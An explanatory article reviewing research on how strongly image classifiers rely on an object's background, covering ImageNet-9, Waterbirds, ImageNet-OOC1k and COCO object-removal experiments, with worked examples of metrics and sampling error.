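# How much image classifiers depend on context, class by class

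## What it means for a classifier to depend on an object's surroundings

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "drake" or "basketball". It learns from a large collection of photographs labelled by people. Objects seldom appear alone in these photographs. Ducks sit on water, and a basketball usually comes with players and a court, so a classifier can learn the surroundings along with the object, or even instead of it. Ordinary accuracy, the share of new photographs that receive the right label, does not show which has happened. An average over many classes also reveals little about any one class, because a classifier may recognise one kind of object anywhere but fail to recognise another without its usual surroundings.

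### How a convolutional network arrives at a label

Most of the evidence on single classes comes from convolutional networks (CNNs), in which each layer applies the same small learned filters across the whole image. In later layers, the grid of positions gets coarser and the filters respond to more elaborate patterns. ResNet-50, a CNN used in many of these experiments, typically starts with a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and ends with a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding 2,048 numbers that describe how strongly the filters responded around that spot. The network averages the 49 cells into one list of 2,048 numbers. It then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of that list, using weights learned for that class, and chooses the class with the highest score as the label.

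Weighting first and averaging afterwards gives the same total, as Karjauv (2026) points out in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, so one can read off a score for every class in every cell. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, sort the cells by whether they lie on the object:

score of a class = (sum over object cells) + (sum over context cells)

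The formula treats both sums alike, and so does ordinary training, which rewards a larger margin between the right class's score and the others, whichever sum it comes from. Setpal and Liu illustrate the result with a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds, a two-class dataset whose training photographs mostly show water birds by the water and land birds on land. Accuracy was 98% on normal images and 41% on images with mismatched backgrounds, which is worse than random guessing. Both figures are averages over the two classes, and the dataset was designed to provoke this failure.

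The split is arithmetically exact, but it doesn't cleanly separate the object from its surroundings, because each cell in the last grid draws on a wide, overlapping patch of the photograph. A cell over the reeds next to a duck also contains information about the duck. To find out what the duck contributes, researchers therefore change the photograph and run the network again. But a standard classifier has no "none of these" option, so it still gives a label from its list to a photograph with the object painted out, and that label is sometimes right by accident.

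The usual list of classes comes from ImageNet, the photograph collection behind a yearly recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that the contest settled on in 2012. It has 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog, with between 732 and 1,300 training photographs per class. Each class also has 50 validation photographs, which researchers keep out of training and use for testing. Paid workers drew a box around every instance of the labelled object in all 50,000 validation photographs. Researchers can use these boxes to hide the object in every class without new annotation, but having only 50 photographs per class limits what they can conclude about a single class.

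### Objects, backgrounds and features

The foreground is the set of pixels that belong to the object the label names, marked by a box or an outline (a mask). The background, or context, is everything else in the picture, including other objects. In a photograph labelled "basketball", for example, the players are background. A box takes less work to draw than an outline but is less precise. It includes some background in the corners around a round or slanting object, so blacking out the box also hides some context, and keeping only the box leaves some context visible.

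The terms "core" and "spurious", by contrast, describe features, the visual patterns to which a network responds. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) define a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that often appears with the object but isn't part of it. They give fingers as a spurious feature for the class "band aid". Spurious features can still be useful for classification, and a network picks up fingers because they predict band aids in the training photographs.

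For the class drake, Singla and Feizi found that adding noise over any of the spurious features cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while adding noise over any of the core features cut it by less than 5%. They tested each feature on the 65 training photographs in which it was strongest, so the effect may be less pronounced in drake photographs generally.

### Removing, replacing, adding noise

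To find out whether a region matters, an experimenter can remove it, put something else in its place, or degrade it with noise.

Removing a background is harder than it sounds because a CNN needs a complete rectangle of pixels. The background has to be painted black or grey instead, and the network still processes the painted area as part of the image. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet-50 labelled the results crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which parts they had covered. Training the network on partly blacked-out images reduced the problem.

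Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, found a related effect in image retrieval, where a program searches a collection for more objects of the same kind. They greyed out everything around an object before the search. ConvNeXt-L, a more modern CNN, kept an average of 66% of its full-image accuracy over all categories. Across the networks they tested, when a search failed because the context was missing, the network's description of the object had typically moved closer to objects on plain backgrounds than to the object's own category. A grey fill is therefore also a context, and there is no reason to expect it to suit all classes equally.

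A mask can even produce the result an experimenter is looking for. Karjauv used a photograph of a garden spider on its web, in which ResNet-50 labelled the cells over the web "spider web". When a solid mask covered the spider, several of those cells switched to "garden spider", which could suggest that the web alone was enough to produce that label. When Karjauv instead erased the spider with a generative model, the web cells stayed "spider web". Adding the same mask to the spiderless picture again turned some of them into "garden spider", so the mask caused at least part of the switch in this photograph.

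An experimenter can avoid leaving a blank by pasting the object onto the background of another photograph, as Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did for the ImageNet-9 test sets in *Noise or Signal*, or by filling the hole where an object was with plausible generated content, a technique known as inpainting. The result looks more like a photograph, but the new content adds evidence that the classifier can use. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned inpainting because a program trained on many images of insects on flowers may fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

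Noise leaves the content in place and makes it harder to read. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, add random values of equal strength either to the object's pixels or to all the others, and compare the accuracy that remains. Their relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) puts the gap on a common scale:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

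Here a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the foreground, and ā is the mean of the two. The denominator is the largest possible gap between the two accuracies given their mean, so RFS runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does.

Suppose a class scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object. The mean is 70%, so the gap could have been at most 60 points (100% against 40%), and RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. A class that scores 95% and 85% has a mean of 90%, so the gap could have been at most 20 points, and RFS is 10/20, or 0.5. The second class has the higher RFS even though its gap is smaller. Dividing by the largest possible gap is defensible, but it means that RFS values aren't comparable with raw drops in accuracy.

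### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Asking whether a class depends on its context can mean asking whether the network still recognizes the object without its surroundings, or whether the surroundings are enough without the object. Object-only accuracy measures the first. It is the share of the class's images that the network still labels correctly when the background is removed. Background-only accuracy measures the second. It is the share of the class's images that still get the class's label when the object is removed. A class can score high on both measures or low on both, because a photograph can hold enough evidence in both the object and the background, or in neither, as these invented figures show.

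| Invented class | Ordinary accuracy | Object-only accuracy | Background-only accuracy | What the network needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 70% | either one |
| B | 80% | 75% | 5% | the object |
| C | 80% | 10% | 70% | the surroundings |
| D | 80% | 10% | 5% | both together |

Ordinary accuracy is the same in every row. An experimenter who only hides the object would classify both A and C as context-driven, although A does nearly as well on a blank background. They would also conclude that D does not depend on context, but accuracy on D collapses without it.

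The sum of object cells and context cells makes it easy to see how a class like D comes about. Say that the strongest rival class scores 4. If the object contributes 3 points and the context 3, the total of 6 wins, while either part alone loses. With 5 points from the object and 1 from the context, the object carries the class by itself. With 5 from each, either will do. (Real rivals do not hold still when someone blacks out half the picture, so this is a sketch of the logic and no more.)

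Percentages for a class can also hide differences between individual images. Suppose the classifier correctly labels half of a class's images without the background, and half without the object. If these are the same images, either source of evidence is enough for them, and the remaining images need both. If the two halves don't overlap, every image relies on exactly one source. Distinguishing these cases requires an image-by-image count like the one Xiao and colleagues made.

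Checking whether the label stays the same without the context is a blunt test, because it misses changes in score that don't change the label. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, count a cue as evidence for a class if removing it lowers the class's score by more than a set threshold, whether or not the label changes. By that definition, a class that gets 5 points from the object and 5 from the context depends heavily on the context. Removing the context halves its score, but the label doesn't change if the closest rival scores 4.

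Even a drop in a class's score does not necessarily change the prediction. As Setpal and Liu stress, a network's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If a blank background lowers every class's score by 2 points, the prediction does not change.

### What fifty images can show

Any rate measured on a sample of images has sampling error. With n images and a true rate p, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50 images and a true rate of 50%, that is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points. The difference between two such classes, each with its own 50 images, has a standard error of about 10 points, so a class measured at 60% and a class measured at 50% may well be equally robust.

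Sorting all 1,000 classes and reporting the two ends of the list makes the problem worse. If every class had a true rate of exactly 50%, chance alone would still put about one class in a thousand at 36 or more hits out of 50, and about one at 14 or fewer. The list would run from roughly 28% to 72%, and people would start to explain a difference between the top and bottom classes that was due only to chance.

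Real classes do differ, but the same selection effect applies to them. Classes with the highest and lowest rates got there partly by chance, and most would move back towards the middle on new images. Running more networks on the same 50 photographs does not fix this, because all the networks are affected by which photographs happened to be chosen. A rate close to 100% is more reliable, because a class with a true rate of 50% will almost never produce 48 hits out of 50.

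### Default answers

A network can also have a high hit rate on a class when its output depends little on the picture. This can happen when the class is the network's default answer, meaning the class it tends to predict for any degraded image.

A class can have a high hit rate on damaged images simply because the network outputs its label often, so the false-alarm rate matters too. In a hypothetical test with ten classes of 100 images each, the damage is so heavy that the network outputs "frog" for 60% of the images in every class. Frog's hit rate is 60%, but so is its false-alarm rate, because 540 of the 900 other images also get the label "frog". Only 60 of the 600 "frog" outputs are right, or 10%, which is what blind guessing among ten classes would give. The network can still recognise ships, even if it labels only 30 of the 100 ship images correctly, provided it rarely outputs "ship"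 for other images. If it does so for 9 of the 900 others, the false-alarm rate is 1%, and 30 of the 39 "ship" outputs are right, or 77%.

The example is invented, but blacked-out patches did push the ResNet-50 of Jain and colleagues towards maze, crossword puzzle and carton. An experimenter who reports that a class survives some damage should therefore also report how often the same label appears on equally damaged images of other classes. Background-only accuracy needs the same check, because a label triggered by a solid mask in the middle of the picture will look like one triggered by the surroundings. The comparison takes little extra work in ImageNet. Each class has 50 validation images of its own and 49,950 of other classes, so its false-alarm rate has far less sampling error than its hit rate.

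## Putting objects on other backgrounds

A network can use the background only if the background helps identify the object. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, tested whether it does by training a network on backgrounds alone. They took ImageNet photographs with bounding boxes around the objects, blacked out everything inside the boxes, and discarded training photographs with less than half the picture left. They trained AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, on the remaining 289,031. It correctly named the missing object in 14.4% of the 50,000 validation photographs, which were blacked out in the same way. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

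Volunteers also did the task, with the 1,000 classes merged into 127 broader ones because few people can keep 1,000 in mind. The network got 41.7% right from the background alone, and the volunteers got 18.4%. When shown only the object, cropped out of its photograph, the volunteers got 81.3% right and the network got 75.3%.

The volunteers saw only 256 images, about two per class, so each of their scores has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points. The 23-point difference on backgrounds is far larger than that. The 6-point difference on objects is probably real but less certain. The comparison on backgrounds was also uneven, because the network was trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures with the object cut out, and people hardly ever see such pictures.

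An AlexNet with ordinary training did much worse on the blacked-out photographs, at 3.8%. So ImageNet backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the object, but a network trained on whole photographs makes little use of it when the object is removed. The network may never have learned that information, since the object is usually the easier clue, or the blacked-out area may have disrupted its predictions. Zhu and colleagues could not tell which, or how much of the 14.4% came from the surroundings and how much from the size and proportions of the box, which differ between, say, a snake and a giraffe.

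### Stronger networks use backgrounds more and need them less

Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, ran 32 ready-made networks on ImageNet photographs with the object painted white. They used the 31,801 photographs in which the object filled 5% to 70% of the picture. ResNet-18, a small CNN, got 74.3% of the intact photographs right and 0.89% right without the object. A far larger CNN trained on about a billion images scored 87.4% and 5.88%. Among the networks in between, higher accuracy on intact photographs mostly went with higher accuracy without the object.

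Even 5.88% is only about 1,870 photographs, fewer than two per class, so the experiment is informative about networks in general but can't show which classes they can recognize from the background alone.

Sehwag and colleagues then kept the object and replaced everything around it with plain white or a texture. Accuracy fell for all the networks, but less for the stronger ones, which had also got more from the background alone. The stronger networks were therefore closer to class A in the earlier table of invented classes, where either the object or the background is enough.

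How far accuracy fell depended heavily on what replaced the original background. On VOC12, a smaller collection of photographs, accuracy dropped from 95% to 75% on white backgrounds and to 46% on textures. The objects and the missing context were the same in both cases, so the 29-point difference must come from the replacement. Any experiment that compares an intact photograph with an altered one mixes the effect of removing the context with the effect of what replaces it, and separating them requires a control.

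### ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 with such a control in mind. Single ImageNet classes had too few photographs with bounding boxes, so they merged 370 classes into nine groups: dog (116 classes), bird (52), vehicle (42), reptile (36), carnivore (35), insect (27), instrument (26), primate (20) and fish (16). Each group has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. With 450 images, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 7 points for the 50 validation images of a single class. However, a result for "dog" is an average over 116 breeds.

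Every photograph in the set has exactly one box. A program called GrabCut traced the object's outline inside the box, and Xiao and colleagues removed bad outlines from the test set by hand. They then made seven altered versions of each image. The table gives the accuracies of a ResNet-50 trained on all the ImageNet photographs of the nine groups, including those without boxes. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

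| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | intact | intact | 96.3% |
| Same-class | cut out and pasted | from another image of the same group | 89.9% |
| Random-class | cut out and pasted | from an image of a random group | 75.6% |
| Next-class | cut out and pasted | always from the next group on the list | 71.2% |
| Object-only | cut out | black | 84.1% |
| Silhouette | black, in the object's outline | intact | 55.8% |
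| Black box | black rectangle | intact | 34.0% |
| Tiled box | rectangle filled with strips of background | intact | 43.6% |

The network scored 8.5 points higher with a black background than with a random one. A misleading background lowered its score more than having no background, even though black is an unusual background for a network trained on photographs.

### The gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds

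To measure dependence on the background, Xiao and colleagues subtract random-class accuracy from same-class accuracy. In both versions, the pasted object has rough edges and perhaps a rim of its old background. These flaws should lower accuracy about equally in both, so they largely cancel in the subtraction, leaving the effect of a background that fits the object's group.

The gap was calculated for two ResNet-50 models, one trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other on only the nine groups.

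| Test version | ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 classes | ResNet-50 trained on nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Same-class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Random-class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Gap (same-class minus random-class) | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks are equally accurate on intact photographs, and they lost about the same amount on random backgrounds, 19.9 and 20.7 points. The same-class row shows that mismatched backgrounds caused more of the loss in the network trained on nine groups. That network lost 6.4 points when the object moved to another photograph with a matching background, and 14.3 more when the background stopped matching. The network trained on 1,000 classes lost 13.9 points from the move and only 6.0 from the mismatch.

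The 13.9 points may not be due only to rough edges, because moving the object also removes its own background, with its light and scale. A network that has learned 1,000 classes may rely on details missing from another photograph in the same broad group. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in other architectures, with gaps of about 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine groups. They could not explain the pattern. More training images made no noticeable difference to the gap, and finer classes reduced it only slightly.

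The gap probably also understates how much a mismatched background reduces accuracy. The random draw should pick the object's own group about one time in nine, so random-class backgrounds are slightly easier than consistently wrong ones. With next-class backgrounds, which never match, the network trained on nine groups scored 18.7 points lower than with same-class backgrounds. Some groups also share surroundings, so when a dog is pasted onto the lawn from a photograph of a fox, the background comes from a different class but the scene changes little.

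### What the black box leaks

Background-only accuracy has a different problem. The black rectangle that replaces the object still shows roughly how large the object was in the photograph, and that size varies from group to group. To estimate how much this matters, Xiao and colleagues tested networks that had no reason to learn about backgrounds.

A ResNet-50 trained only on cut-out objects against black, with no scenery, still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, twice the rate for guessing. Another ResNet-50, trained on objects with random backgrounds that didn't help predict the label, got about 15% right. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first network learned to use object size, which is easy to measure against black, while the second mostly did not because size is harder to measure in a cluttered scene.

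This leak is small compared with the 34% and 44% that the network in the table scored with a black or tiled box, but it isn't negligible. A network with normal training may use box size more or less than the one trained on cut-outs, so subtracting 23 from 34 doesn't measure the effect of context.

Blacking out an object along its outline leaves more information about its class than covering it with a black rectangle. The network in the table scored 55.8% when the black area followed the outline, almost 22 points more than with a rectangle. A bird's outline is good evidence that the object is a bird. Some of the extra accuracy may also come from the real background between the outline and the edges of the box, which the rectangle hides.

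### Images that need their background

Xiao and colleagues also made the image-by-image count mentioned earlier. They compared the network's answers on the original image, the random-class version, which stood in for the object alone, and the tiled version, which stood in for the background alone. They counted the background as necessary if the network was right on the original and wrong on the random-class version. This was true of 35% of the images for a ResNet-50 trained only on the photographs with boxes.

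This network got 86.0% of images right with their original backgrounds and 53.6% right on random backgrounds, a net loss of 32.4 points. The net loss is about 3 points smaller than the 35% because the network got some images wrong in the original but right on a random background. Its accuracy on same-class backgrounds was 73.8%, so 12.2 points of the net loss, more than a third, occurred even when the new background came from the right class. Many of the images that "need the background" may therefore fail only because they lost their own background or because the object was cut out imperfectly.

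The figure also comes from a weak network. The ResNet-50 trained on all the photographs of the nine groups, about four times as many, lost a net 20.7 points of accuracy when random backgrounds replaced the originals. The share of images that need the background depends on the network and its training as much as on the images.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to remove the dependence by training on random-class images, in which the background doesn't predict the label. The new network got 71.5% right on random backgrounds, up from 53.6%, and its accuracy barely changed from one background to another. But its accuracy on intact photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%, because it no longer used the background, which usually does help predict the label.

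### The worst background for each object

Xiao and colleagues also searched for harmful backgrounds, since a random one may happen to be harmless. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background from another group made the network predict the background's group instead of the object's.

This result reflects the worst of many attempts on each object, so it sounds more alarming than it is. If each of 450 backgrounds had an independent 1-in-400 chance of making the network misclassify a given object, the network would misclassify about two-thirds of objects on at least one background, even though each background alone would have almost no effect.

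Most insect backgrounds made the network answer "insect" for few of the objects that were not insects, but a small number did so for many, and the most effective one did so for 52%. For 66.55% of non-insect objects, at least one insect background produced this error. Xiao and colleagues report similar results for the other groups.

Only a few insect backgrounds led the network to predict "insect", so those backgrounds must contain something that makes this prediction much more likely. If the network predicted "insect" by default whenever a picture looked pasted together, most insect backgrounds would have been about equally effective. The result doesn't show that insects are hard to recognise on other backgrounds.

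### From a wrong background to degrees of wrongness

ImageNet-9 divides backgrounds into matching and non-matching. If dogs and carnivores are separate groups, a wolf placed on the snowy background of a husky photo counts as a mismatch, just as a wolf in a living room does, even though wolves in snow are not unusual. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) introduces ImageNet-OOC1k, a dataset built to measure what happens as the mismatch grows.

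They needed a number for how far apart two classes are, and they took it from classifiers themselves. If two classes have similar lists of weights in a classifier's last step, the same features raise both their scores. With u_i and u_j as the lists for classes i and j, the distance between the classes is

distance = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (|u_i| |u_j|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so only their direction matters. For example, an invented classifier with two features might have weights of (3, 1) for hen, (2, 2) for duck and (−1, 3) for television. The cosine for hen and duck is 8 / (√10 × √8), or 0.89, so their distance is 0.11. For hen and television, the cosine is 0 and the distance is 1.

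Bersch and colleagues calculated these distances in ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked all the object classes by distance from the class originally in the photograph. To get empty backgrounds, they erased the objects with an inpainting program, under human supervision, and kept only results that looked clean. In the main experiment, they pasted up to four cut-out objects from each of 918 classes onto 260 of these backgrounds at random positions, which made 953,862 pictures.

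Of the 35 networks tested, 17 are CNNs, from ResNet-34 to the more recent ConvNeXt family. Another 17 are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others. The last is CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text.

#### Objects and backgrounds separately

On plain backgrounds, the networks were 12 to 16 points less accurate than on the intact photographs. Accuracy differed little between black, white and soft random noise backgrounds. These results are averages over hundreds of classes, so the networks may still recognize a particular class much better on one of the three backgrounds than on the others.

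Six representative networks classified 13.3% of images correctly on average when shown only the inpainted background. This is more than double the best score that Sehwag and colleagues found with white patches. Newer networks and the choice of photographs may explain part of the difference, but a clean fill probably also lets a network make better use of the scene. About 25% of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class, compared with 2.9% when Bersch and colleagues shuffled the true labels. Other wrong answers named the scenery, such as "seashore" for a coast.

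Neither study reports object-only accuracy for single classes. Xiao and colleagues give an average over the nine groups, and Bersch and colleagues give results for each network and each plain background. The ImageNet-9 test images are public, so anyone could calculate this accuracy for each group with reasonable precision. ImageNet-OOC1k would be less suitable because it has only 12,321 cut-out objects for 918 classes, or about 13 per class, and a rate near 50% measured on 13 objects has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Pasting the same 13 objects onto more backgrounds wouldn't make them more representative of their class.

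#### Accuracy and distance

When Bersch and colleagues moved objects from the most similar backgrounds to the most dissimilar ones, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points depending on the network, with an average of 14.5. This drop can't simply be added to the 12 to 16 points lost on plain backgrounds, because that loss is measured from intact photographs. The drop here is measured from pictures in which the object has already been pasted into the wrong scene at a new size and position.

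The fall could be a side effect of how Bersch and colleagues made the pictures, for instance if distant objects happened to be smaller. They checked 18 properties of the pasted objects, including size, position and outline, and found almost no relation to distance. The choice of objects mattered more, because some cut-outs are hard to recognise on any background. Adjusting for this, placement and the general difficulty of each background reduced the average fall from 14.5 to 9.9 points, but it remained in all 35 networks.

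The trend also doesn't hold for every background. Bersch and colleagues used five of the networks to calculate whether accuracy fell or rose with distance on each of the 260 backgrounds. It rose on 76 of them, clearly on 25 of those. The backgrounds where accuracy fell most with distance were mainly nature scenes, while those with a weak or reversed trend were more often places such as rooms and streets. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes may create narrower expectations about what belongs in them, but they haven't tested this.

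The reversals may instead reflect how hard the objects are to recognise, because the scores for single backgrounds don't seem to include the adjustment for hard objects. The classes nearest to a kitchen are mostly household things, and those farthest away are mostly animals. If household things are harder to recognise than animals on any background, accuracy in kitchens will rise with distance even if the kitchen has no effect. The same difference would make accuracy fall with distance in a forest. Repeating the analysis with the adjustment would show how many of the 76 reversals remain.

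#### Evidence that the network has but does not use

Bersch and colleagues read a provisional label from each image patch in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. In some of the images that the network misclassified, many patches had the right label. The right class was among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that could promote the second-ranked class if its patches formed a compact cluster corrected 4,277 such errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, measured on the same images that they had used to choose the rule's settings.

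For these pictures, the network still found evidence of the object on the new background. It failed to recognise the object because the rest of the evidence outweighed this when the network combined them. Whether CNNs fail in the same way is untested, but they could, because their final score is also a sum over object cells and context cells.

### Is the distance circular?

Bersch and colleagues use a measure of distance that comes from classifiers to predict classifiers' mistakes. A sceptic could say that the result follows from the measure itself. If two classes have similar weights, a background that raises the score of one will also raise the score of the other, so it does less harm.

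The narrow form of the objection is that networks do badly along this scale because their own weights went into it. Bersch and colleagues tested this by comparing networks that had contributed to the scale with those that had not. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points in the eight of 35 networks that had contributed, 13.3 points in 21 networks from unrelated families, and 17.2 points in six relatives of the contributors that had not contributed themselves. They also measured each contributor along a scale made from its own weights alone, and then along the scales of other networks. For seven of the eight, the average falls were nearly the same, at 11.4 points along their own scales and 11.1 along the others. The exception, ResNet-101, fell by 24.3 points along its own scale and 10.9 along the others, but the other 34 networks also fell by 20.5 points along ResNet-101's scale.

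The broader objection is that any scale made by training on ImageNet labels will give this result, and the controls for this are less reassuring. Bersch and colleagues took three networks trained without labels to represent images, added one layer to each, and trained only that layer on the ImageNet classes. Scales made from the new layers again showed a decline, of 8 to 12 points. But when they instead measured how similar the representations of images in two classes were in one of these networks, DINOv2, accuracy fell at first and then rose to about 2 points above where it began. Distances in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree of meanings, also gave a U-shaped curve. With distances taken from CLIP's text descriptions of the classes, accuracy also recovered at the far end of the scale for most networks.

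The controls deal with the narrow objection, but the broader one mostly stands. Bersch and colleagues accept that the result depends on a scale that reflects how classifiers tell classes apart, and they argue that this is the right kind of scale for studying which class a classifier predicts. That is reasonable, but it makes the phrase "semantic distance" in their subtitle misleading. Objects become harder to recognise, on average, as the surroundings favour classes that share less of the classifier's evidence with the object. They do not become steadily harder to recognise as the surroundings become less related in meaning. No one has yet checked whether the scale matches what people would call a strange background.

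### When two backgrounds make no difference

All these experiments measure dependence by comparing a network's predictions on two or more backgrounds. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) shows that a network can make the same prediction on different backgrounds even when it uses them.

The study used 72 networks and the pasted images of ImageNet-9. Twenty-four were ready-made ImageNet classifiers, and the other 48 came from training six architectures, including ResNet-50, on different versions of the ImageNet-9 images. The study selected pairs of images that showed the same object on two backgrounds and for which the network's score differed by less than 0.02, so changing the background had almost no net effect. Some of these pairs were still sensitive when the backgrounds were damaged in other ways, meaning that the predicted class changed or the probability of the right class moved by at least 0.20.

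To identify such pairs in advance, You starts both images from the same blur and sharpens them step by step, recording the difference between the two scores at each step. If the scores diverge and then meet again at the end, the background was affecting the network even though the final comparison shows no difference. You calls the average size of these temporary differences fragility. It separated sensitive pairs from the rest well, scoring 0.878 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The total response, which adds up all the differences regardless of how the pair ends, scored 0.433.

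By You's definitions, fragility and total response are the same quantity for any pair with no net effect, so they should do equally well among such pairs. The low score for total response makes sense only if the comparison also included pairs with a net effect, or differed in some other way. This doesn't affect the evidence for hidden sensitivity, which comes from what happened when the backgrounds were damaged.

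How the images are revealed also matters. Uncovering the same pairs patch by patch, instead of sharpening them all over, increased the total response by about 80% and more than quadrupled fragility. The two procedures ranked the networks by total response in almost unrelated orders, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.26. Differences in the direction of the final effect were more stable, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.77.

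The simple before-and-after comparison was still the best of the measures that You compared for ordinary background dependence, where a classifier recognises an object but gets it wrong on a mismatched background. But if a class's accuracy is the same on two sets of backgrounds, the comparison can't show whether its objects are recognisable anywhere or the two sets happened to do equal harm. Testing more kinds of background is the only way to find out.

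## Removing one object from a photograph of several

Replacing a whole background shows that the surroundings matter, but not which part of them. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed one object at a time. They used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with an outline around each object from 80 classes. Context here means only the other labelled objects in the picture, so a monitor is context for a keyboard, but the wall behind it and the lighting are not.

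Most COCO photographs contain several objects, so the classifier scores each of the 80 classes separately instead of choosing one label. It can therefore classify a photograph as having no keyboard. The classifier is built on VGG-19, an older CNN. It keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the picture instead of averaging over positions, so even a small monitor in a corner can affect the keyboard score.

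To remove an object, Shetty and colleagues enlarged its outline slightly, blanked the pixels inside and filled the hole with an inpainting network. They based this network on their earlier *Adversarial Scene Editing* (Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, 2018), and did not train it to change the classifier's predictions. They removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture, because with larger ones the network would have to generate most of the scene. The results therefore don't cover close-ups, such as an elephant that fills the frame.

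### The test

Take a photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse. Shetty and colleagues make three copies, each with one of the objects missing, and compare the keyboard score on all three. Two of the copies still show the keyboard, and both should score at least as high as the copy without it. The test has two versions:

- strict violation: the lowest score among the copies with the keyboard is below the score of the copy without it
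- averaged violation: the mean score of the copies with the keyboard is below the score of the copy without it

The violation rate of a class is the share of its photographs in which this happens. Suppose the keyboard score is 0.40 without the monitor, 0.80 without the mouse and 0.55 without the keyboard. The lowest score with the keyboard present is 0.40, which is below 0.55, so the photograph violates the strict version. The mean of 0.40 and 0.80 is 0.60, which is above 0.55, so it does not violate the averaged version. Every averaged violation is also a strict violation, because the lowest score cannot be higher than the mean.

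If each object added a fixed amount to the keyboard score, a strict violation would mean that some other object added more than the keyboard did. The test does not show whether the keyboard adds too little or the other object too much. A violation also doesn't require a wrong answer. In one photograph that Shetty and colleagues show, the keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with the monitors removed. If these are the values before the last step, which turns scores into probabilities, they correspond to about 99% and 88%. The classifier would then still find the keyboard with the monitors removed, but it would wrongly find one with the keyboard removed.

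The strict rate also depends on how many other objects are in the picture. Suppose the keyboard score varied only by chance, whichever object was removed. With one other object, the copy without the keyboard would score higher than the other copy half the time. With n other objects, it would score higher than at least one of the other copies n/(n + 1) of the time, or 80% of the time with four. A class that usually appears in crowded scenes can therefore have a higher strict rate than one that usually appears with a single other object, even if the classifier relies on context equally for both. This affects the averaged rate much less.

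### Accurate classes that fail the test

Averaged over all classes, the strict violation rate was 34% and the averaged rate was 24%. The classifier's mean average precision over the 80 classes was 0.60. Average precision measures how well a class's score ranks the test photographs, and it is 1 if every photograph with the object ranks above every photograph without it.

The mouse detector had an average precision of 0.88, yet it failed the strict test in 95% of cases. The keyboard, sink and tennis racket detectors also had average precision above 0.8 and failed the test in more than 50% of cases, with keyboard at 58%. The book, sports ball and baseball bat detectors were somewhat less accurate and also failed in more than 50% of cases. The zebra, elephant and giraffe detectors were both accurate and robust.

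Average precision can be high for a context-driven class because the same objects tend to appear together in the test photographs as in the training photographs. If computer mice nearly always lie next to keyboards, a detector that ranks photographs of keyboards first will also put most of the mice near the top. It needs to detect the mouse itself only to rule out desks without one.

Shetty and colleagues attribute the robustness of the three animals to their distinctive appearance. That is plausible, but the test is also easier for an animal that shares its photographs with few other labelled objects. Grass and trees are not among the 80 classes, so the test never removes them, and a zebra detector that depended on grassland could still pass.

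The 58% for keyboard is similarly hard to interpret. Chance alone would give 67% in photographs with two other objects, so the keyboard probably still matters a good deal to its own score. The 95% for mouse is more striking, because chance would reach that rate only with 19 other objects in the photograph.

### Which objects the classifier relies on

The violation rates don't show which object was responsible, but the examples suggest some pairs. Recognizing a keyboard depended on the monitor, and recognizing a skateboard or frisbee depended on people. Recognizing a person could also depend on an object. In a photograph of a small, distant person with a kite, the kite kept the "person" score high after the person was removed.

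Shetty and colleagues relate these pairs to how often objects appear together. For two classes A and B, they divide the number of photographs with both by the number with A. At least 90% of photographs with a skateboard, surfboard, tennis racket or handbag also contain a person, but people appear in many photographs without these objects. Mouse, keyboard and monitor often appear together, whichever is taken as A. A network can learn to detect an object's partner instead of the object itself when the partner is larger or easier to detect, as a person is next to a skateboard.

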